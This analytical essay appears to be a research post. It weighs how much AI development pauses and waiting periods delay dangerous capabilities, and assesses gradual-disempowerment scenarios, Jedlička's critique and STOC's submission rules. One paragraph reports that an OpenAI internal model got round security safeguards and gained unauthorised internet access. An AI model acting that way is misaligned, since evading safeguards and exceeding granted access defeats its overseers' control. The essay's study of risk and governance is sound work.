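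A calculation helps to separate the two explanations. Suppose Anthropic is in the lead and its nearest rival, L days behind, continues at its own pace. If the delay sets Anthropic's progress back by d days, dangerous capabilities arrive later by d or L days, whichever is smaller. If Anthropic had stopped all its research for six weeks, d would be 42, and with a rival two weeks behind, those capabilities would arrive 14 days later. For rivals alone to reduce this to 2 or 3 days, the nearest would have to be only 2 or 3 days behind. If the capabilities arrive 2 or 3 days later but the nearest rival is further behind than that, d must be 2 or 3, and the result would be the same if Anthropic had no rivals.

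Amodei writes that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A gap of a few days is consistent with that, but would be a coincidence. The AI Futures Project could settle whether rivals are the reason its result is only 2 to 3 days by running its model again with every company delaying pretraining by six weeks. If the result stayed the same, rivals would not be the reason. The calculation also assumes that Anthropic would reach dangerous capabilities first. If another company would, Anthropic's delay might not postpone them at all.

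The catching up could happen because research continues during a delay. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for a common limit on how well pretrained models may predict text. But they think later stages of training may already be able to turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. While the limit held, researchers would keep finding better algorithms that they couldn't yet use. When it ended, a company could apply all of them at once and return close to the earlier trend. A six-week delay would have the same effect on a smaller scale, since the January run can use whatever Anthropic's researchers discover in November and December.

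Anthropic is also trying a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on improving future models. Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such waits would postpone superintelligence. Lifland gives estimates for two earlier milestones, the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work.

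| Measure | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|
| Pretraining delay of six weeks | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks for automated AI research and 4 weeks for white-collar work (Lifland); 37 days for superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| Longer wait | With 60–90 days, about 2 months for automated AI research and 3.5–5 months for white-collar work (Lifland); with 60 days, 126 days for superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |

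The 14-day wait does more than the six-week delay because a company repeats it with each new model. Gould and Bostock explain that even the longer wait achieves little because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. The substitute for the delayed model again comes from inside the company. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that it might take six more generations of models to reach the most dangerous levels. Six waits would add 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one.

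The estimate of 2 to 3 days is poor evidence that rivals would replace Anthropic, because Anthropic postponed only one activity and continued with others. It may have slowed those down too. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), it moved more than 100 technical staff from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to alignment and similar work. If the estimate leaves this out, the real delay may be longer.

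Or the pause may have caused hardly any delay. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post of the announcement, one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose such a trick. Some outside evaluators have access similar to that of Anthropic's employees, and they could compare the company's use of computing power before and during the pause.

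Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. But if Lifland is right, Anthropic gave up only a few days of research progress. It could still lose customers if its next model reaches them six weeks late, so the cost to the business may be much larger than the benefit to the world.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. On the day of Amodei's essay, OpenAI's leaders called for limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. This behaviour doesn't fit a simple story of replacement either, but OpenAI's delay came first and had its own cause, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if Anthropic really stopped.

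### Stopping together

When an actor stops completely, the replacement's lag limits the delay, however long the stop lasts. Amodei's figures for the gaps between developers give rough limits:

| Who stops advancing AI | Who takes over | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Another American company | A few months |
| All American companies | Chinese companies | Usually 6–12 months |
| Every leading developer | Smaller developers, or one that cheats | Unknown; depends on how well others can check |

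If Anthropic alone stopped for two years, it would delay dangerous capabilities by at most a few months. The AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, so it wants an international agreement that includes China. Developers would therefore have to change course together.

These limits assume the others would carry on at the same speed. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post thinks Chinese companies have fallen behind because Anthropic and OpenAI made it harder to train on the outputs of their models. If so, Chinese progress depends partly on American progress, and an American stop would slow Chinese companies too. But if only Anthropic stopped, its engineers and customers might move to OpenAI and speed it up.

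The replacement may also arrive on time but be more dangerous. Amodei argues that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of its builders. The same commenter gives an example of why a company that believes this might refuse to stop alone. Suppose there is an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if somebody else does. If Anthropic stepped aside and a rival took over at once, advanced AI would arrive on the same date, but the chance of things going badly would double from 20% to 40%.

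On those numbers, who acts makes little difference to when advanced AI arrives but a large difference to whether it ends in disaster. Someone who says "others will build it anyway" has addressed only the timing. However, the numbers are invented, and any company in the race could claim to be the careful one. To test that claim, an investigator would have to compare how the companies have handled similar risks, such as how long each took to fix a known weakness and whether it released its model in the meantime.

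## Checking a whole scenario for forces that push back

Gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence, is broader than Critch's Production Web because it includes culture and government as well as companies. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, the conference version of their paper "Gradual Disempowerment", that this process could permanently disempower humanity even if AI improves in small steps and no AI system ever seizes power.

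Kulveit and colleagues begin with why large institutions serve people at all. People partly control institutions on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people to function, which keeps them roughly in line with what people want. A company needs staff fit to work, and an army needs soldiers who will follow orders. Kulveit and colleagues call this second influence implicit alignment. If AI does the work, both kinds of influence weaken. AI may also make institutions better at pursuing the goals they already have, including goals that harm people. Alexander made much the same argument about a single coffee plantation.

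As with the Production Web, feedback might explain the practices that lead to the catastrophe, but not the catastrophe itself. In this scenario, the economy, culture and the state each have a different practice.

### The economy

In the scenario's economy, companies give jobs, and later decisions, to AI. Incentives mostly drive this, as they did when the boards dropped their check-ins, though selection could also contribute.

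Most of the evidence is current trends extended into the future. Companies replace staff when software is cheaper, which supports the scenario's early steps. But a trend in customer service or programming doesn't show what a company would lose by keeping a board that can overrule its software. The scenario needs an estimate of that loss, for the same reason the two-firm example needed the careful firm's payoff.

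The story has a bigger gap after the jobs have gone. People influence the economy by choosing how to spend their wages, but owners influence it too. Suppose AI does all the work and every company still belongs to human shareholders. The income that used to go to workers now goes to the shareholders, who spend it on what they want. By the Federal Reserve's figures, the richest tenth of American households own about nine tenths of the shares that Americans hold, so this could be a disaster for most people, but some people would still be in control. For humanity as a whole to lose control, the owners would have to lose it too, which again raises Christiano's question about how a company stops serving its shareholders.

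A defender of the scenario could argue that owners would plausibly lose control of companies. Most people who own shares through a pension fund have little idea what those companies do. If a company harms the public because its rivals do the same, one owner who notices can sell her shares, but that won't stop the harm. However, shareholders know just as little today and still get their dividends. It would help to know whether owners' instructions have less effect in heavily automated companies than in similar ones that people run.

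### Culture

In the cultural part of the scenario, people and companies use AI to write, select and pass on stories, news and opinions. Ideas undergo selection while the systems that produce them learn from feedback. Until now only people could carry an idea, which limited how harmful a successful idea could be, because a belief that quickly ruined everyone who held it would run out of believers. If AI systems also write, recommend and read, an idea could spread without that limit.

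The "Moloch's Bargain" experiment gives the learning part modest support, since most of the changes it found were small.

The scenario shows that culture changes, but not that people lose influence over it. If viewers prefer films made by AI, the culture has changed because of what they want. To call this a loss of influence, researchers would have to show that material spreads although people would reject it on reflection. They can't show that with clicks and viewing figures, but they can with experiments. Before the 2018 American midterm elections, the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Those who did were slightly happier and used Facebook less after the payments ended, so some of their earlier use was probably habit. Yet the typical participant had wanted about $100 to deactivate for that long.

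Researchers could repeat this kind of trial every few years with AI companions or AI-written news. If the scenario is right, the gap between what people consume and what they would choose on reflection should grow. If the gap stayed the same, AI would be changing culture without reducing people's control over it.

### The state

Governments can use AI to run offices, police streets and fight wars, and can raise money by taxing AI companies instead of wages. The mechanism is again mostly incentives, because a government that refuses may fall behind its rivals. The scenario's distinctive claim is that states treated their citizens well in the past because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that countries that educated people and gave them a say had richer economies and better armies. This is a functional explanation of political rights, and its feedback could have worked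 through rulers who foresaw the gains, through defeat in war, or through imitation of successful neighbours.

Some of the evidence comes from rentier states, which fund themselves with oil or other resources instead of taxing their citizens. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross reported that oil wealth was associated with less democracy, using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and reported in 2011 that they did not generally become less democratic as their oil income grew. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the effect began only in the 1970s, when governments took control of oil that foreign companies had been selling.

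Even if states granted rights because they needed people, they may not take rights away when the need ends. Pettit distinguishes why a practice exists from why it would survive a disturbance, and courts, parties and voters' expectations may now sustain rights that military competition first produced. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one, but it is only a partial test because it still needed its people for nearly everything else.

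Retired people are another useful comparison, because few of them work or fight, yet pensions are among the largest items in most rich countries' budgets. Retired people vote, and workers expect to retire. A defender of the scenario could reply that pensions last because of these workers, and that nobody has seen how pensioners would fare in a state that needed no workers.

The story also has to include a government's decision to take something away, whether by canceling an election, ignoring a court or letting benefits fall below what people need. If a ruler does this because he no longer fears his citizens, he is a culprit and the story isn't agentless. For the story to be agentless, officials would have to neglect people without meaning to, and voters would have to fail to correct them.

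### How losses in one domain spread

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the three domains may reinforce one another. Economic power shapes cultural narratives and political decisions, and cultural change affects how people buy and vote. Companies may therefore have already influenced the governments that people hope will restrain them.

Each of these connections is a separate causal claim, and together they may still produce only a limited loss. Suppose people lose half a point of political influence for every point of economic influence they lose, and 0.6 of a point of economic influence for every point of political influence they lose. An initial loss of one point of economic influence then leads to further economic losses of 0.3, 0.09, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.43 points. The feedback makes the loss about 43% larger before it levels off. The loss would keep growing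 without another push only if the product of the two rates were 1 or more.

Links through culture would add to the total. "Mutually reinforcing" describes both cases, but an irreversible loss requires either the stronger feedback or some other reason people couldn't recover. The paper has no estimates that would distinguish the two cases.

Economic losses may also prompt a political response that reduces them. For example, people who lose their jobs may vote for a government that taxes AI companies and shares out the money.

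### A critique from sociology

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes the risk worse. He blames technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. He says the scenarios show societies drifting towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although new technology has repeatedly provoked revolts, laws and new political movements.

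His other main target is the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whose *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an accumulative one. In the accumulative kind, smaller harms weaken society until some event causes a collapse it can't recover from. In her example, set in 2040, fake content has made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments watch their citizens constantly. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash, people who no longer trust their institutions riot, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

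Jedlička finds her use of systems theory productive but overstates the case in saying that the feedback in her account only ever aggravates the crisis and that people hardly act. Her diagram of rising danger is a zigzag whose dips stand for local recoveries. She also writes that society's capacity to correct itself shrinks as damage builds up, and lists as an open problem how to tell when negative feedback can no longer contain an escalating process. Citizens in her account also resist by objecting to surveillance, and governments respond with more of it.

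His complaint does apply to how little Kasirzadeh says about the strength of these recoveries. She considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing COVID-19, a regional outbreak that became a global emergency. But the pandemic is also an example of recovery. Scientists had effective vaccines within a year, and world output fell by about 3% in 2020 and passed its earlier level in 2021. Anyone who argues that damage will accumulate has to explain why such recoveries would keep falling short.

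### The mechanisms he adds

Jedlička starts with interpretation, because people respond to what they believe about AI as well as to its actual effects. He uses Merton's idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy, such as when customers wrongly believe a bank is failing, withdraw their money and so make it fail. A prophecy can also be self-defeating. If enough people expect AI to take control from them, they may prevent it.

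Shared beliefs can then lead to organised action. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Today's opponents of AI include unions, hunger strikers and people who try to corrupt training data. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise. He also imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose incomes depend on AI, opposed by "anti-AI radicals".

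Lock-in is the tendency of early choices to become hard to reverse, as when Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled the width of its railway tracks. Divergence between regimes means AI will spread differently under the laws and institutions of the European Union, China and the United States, which makes one uniform global outcome less likely. Resistance to pressure, which psychologists call reactance, is the urge to win back a freedom that seems threatened.

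Together these mechanisms could produce what Jedlička calls a social singularity. This is an upheaval that people cause because they expect a technological singularity, a supposed threshold in AI development such as an explosion of machine intelligence. The upheaval may come before the threshold and redirect AI development.

### The same standard for the critic

Each of his mechanisms can work in either direction:

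| Mechanism | How it could slow the loss of control | How it could speed it up |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | People who fear losing control demand limits | Governments that believe a race has begun join it |
| Mobilisation | Workers strike and voters back restrictions | People who earn their living from AI organise to protect it |
| Lock-in | Early safety rules become costly to undo | Early dependence on AI becomes costly to undo |
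| Divergence | Some countries keep people in charge and others copy them | Companies move to countries with looser rules |
| Reactance | People resist software that limits their choices | People resist laws that would restrict their AI companions |

Jedlička accepts much of this. He expects some people to grow attached to AI and defend it, and says a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order. He also says he has not fully specified when each mechanism becomes decisive. His additions therefore show that more futures are possible, but they don't justify his claim that gradual scenarios are unlikely. Since he wants others to include negative feedback, supporters of those scenarios can fairly ask him to estimate its strength.

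Two of the five, lock-in and differences between regimes, aren't negative feedback, which has to grow with the trend or at least respond to it. Lock-in preserves whatever path people have taken, and regimes differ whether or not AI is advancing. Those differences do weaken the claim that everyone would be disempowered, but anyone who relies on them has to explain why the stricter countries wouldn't lose ground, as they do in Critch's third version.

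Mobilisation has the right form for a force that pushes back, and the Swing Riots let us test its links separately. Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth found that riots were more common in parishes that had adopted threshing machines, which supports the link from automation to unrest. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that politicians who favoured extending the vote did better in the 1831 election in constituencies near the riots. Parliament passed the Great Reform Act the next year. This is evidence that people displaced by machines changed what the state did, although the new law still left farm labourers without a vote.

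The Luddites fared worse. The government sent thousands of troops against them, and in 1812 Parliament made breaking the machines punishable by death. Jedlička describes the direct impact of both movements as often short-lived. One had some influence on politics while the other met with force, so we can't tell how much a movement slowed the machines just from knowing that it arose.

### When the people pushing back are no longer needed

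The best defence of "Gradual Disempowerment" is that it includes counter-forces and predicts that they will weaken. Kulveit and colleagues argue, for example, that AI could undermine voting and consumer choice. Jedlička acknowledges that they also discuss revolt, but says they do so only in passing and assume that AI-enhanced security forces would contain it.

Some historical evidence supports the assumption. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow collapsed within three days, partly because soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament building. Strikes also depend on employers needing their workers. In 1981 President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers, and supervisors, military controllers and others kept much of the traffic moving. American screenwriters, whom studios couldn't easily replace at the time, struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract under which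 studios can't require them to use AI. If software can do the strikers' work, employers have less reason to settle.

A simple model shows why this matters. Let L be the share of their present influence that people have lost, from 0 to 1. Suppose automation takes away a fixed amount, a, each year, while people win back what they have lost at a rate k:

yearly change in L = a − kL

The loss stops where the two terms are equal, at L = a/k. If a is 0.06 and k is 0.2, people lose 30% of their influence and keep the rest. Now suppose that people can push back only in proportion to the influence they still have, which is 1 − L:

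yearly change in L = a − kL(1 − L)

L(1 − L) is never more than 1/4, so with k at 0.2 people can never win back more than 0.05 a year. If a is 0.04, the loss stops at about 28%. If a is 0.06, people lose all their influence in about 51 years. The loss takes about 19 of those years to go from 40% to 60%, because the two forces nearly cancel out in that range. An observer during that period might well conclude that resistance had worked.

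The second equation also has a threshold of the kind that worries Kasirzadeh. With a at 0.04, a war or other emergency that pushed the loss past about 72% would start a decline that people could no longer stop. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the two sides could agree that people will resist and still disagree about whether resistance will be enough. The answer depends on how fast people's ability to push back falls as their influence does.

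Jedlička could draw a good reply from his idea that people respond to what they expect. They could act while employers and governments still need them, which would reduce a before L had grown. Their early victories would then have to outlast the bargaining power that won them. The screenwriters' contract ran for only three years, but a constitutional right could last much longer.

Researchers could track how quickly this bargaining power is shrinking. Personal income taxes and social security contributions bring in about half of all tax revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and most of this comes from wages. A steady fall in that share would mean governments were becoming less dependent on workers. Researchers could also compare how much strikers win in industries that software can keep running with how much they win in industries it can't. If strikers won just as much in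 both, the defence would look weaker.

### Five papers per author

In 2026 the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, tried to counter a trend that AI had caused. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding them. The organisers feared that the programme committee would receive too many submissions to discuss papers properly. An extra submission takes its author little effort, and much of the work falls on the committee and its reviewers, so ordinary incentives can produce too many submissions even if nobody wants that.

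After intense debate, the 99 committee members voted to limit each author to five submissions. They also made submissions public, ended author anonymity and required a video of an author explaining the work. Jedlička says the scenarios leave out this kind of response, in which people notice a problem, argue about it and change the rules.

The two previous conferences had each received about 800 submissions. In November 2026, STOC's public list for 2027 showed 1,665. The committee had thought 1,200 to 1,600 a reasonable expectation, or perhaps many more without new policies, so the total exceeded that range even with the cap in place.

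But this doesn't show that the cap did nothing, because without it there might have been more papers still. The committee's figures for other conferences give a rough comparison:

| Conference | Growth over the previous year | STOC's total if it had grown at this rate |
|---|---|---|
| SODA 2027 (algorithms) | 50% | 1,200 |
| ITCS 2027 (theoretical computer science) | 66% | about 1,330 |
| STOC 2027 | about 108% | 1,665 (actual) |
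| ICLR 2027 (machine learning) | 200% | 2,400 |

A comparison with ICLR suggests the rules might have kept more than 700 papers out of STOC. But compared with the two conferences closest to its field, STOC grew faster than expected despite the rules. We therefore can't tell from these comparisons even whether the rules reduced the total number of papers.

The cap's design suggests that it had little effect, because it limits each author to five papers but doesn't limit the number of authors. Just 333 people, each writing alone, could have submitted 1,665 papers without breaking the rule. The cap does seem to have affected some people, since one name appears on five consecutive entries near the top of the list. If many names appeared exactly five times, the cap was probably holding those people back, but if hardly any did, most of the growth came from people it didn't affect.

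The video rule may have a larger effect. The list predates the 16 November video deadline. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a paper without a video by then counts as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. This effect is easy to measure by counting the papers that remained after the deadline.

The committee's real concern was the quality of its discussions. For a committee of 99, going from 800 submissions to 1,665 means about 17 papers per member instead of about eight. Members may use AI to help check proofs, so they may cope with more papers than before. To find out whether the rules worked, the organisers would have to measure how much discussion each paper received and how often later readers found serious errors, then compare both with earlier years.

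STOC describes the new rules as experiments in its call for papers, and the committee plans to use the results to improve later conferences. If the committee tightens the rules whenever submissions rise, this will create negative feedback. But it can change the rules only once a year, and submissions doubled in the past year.
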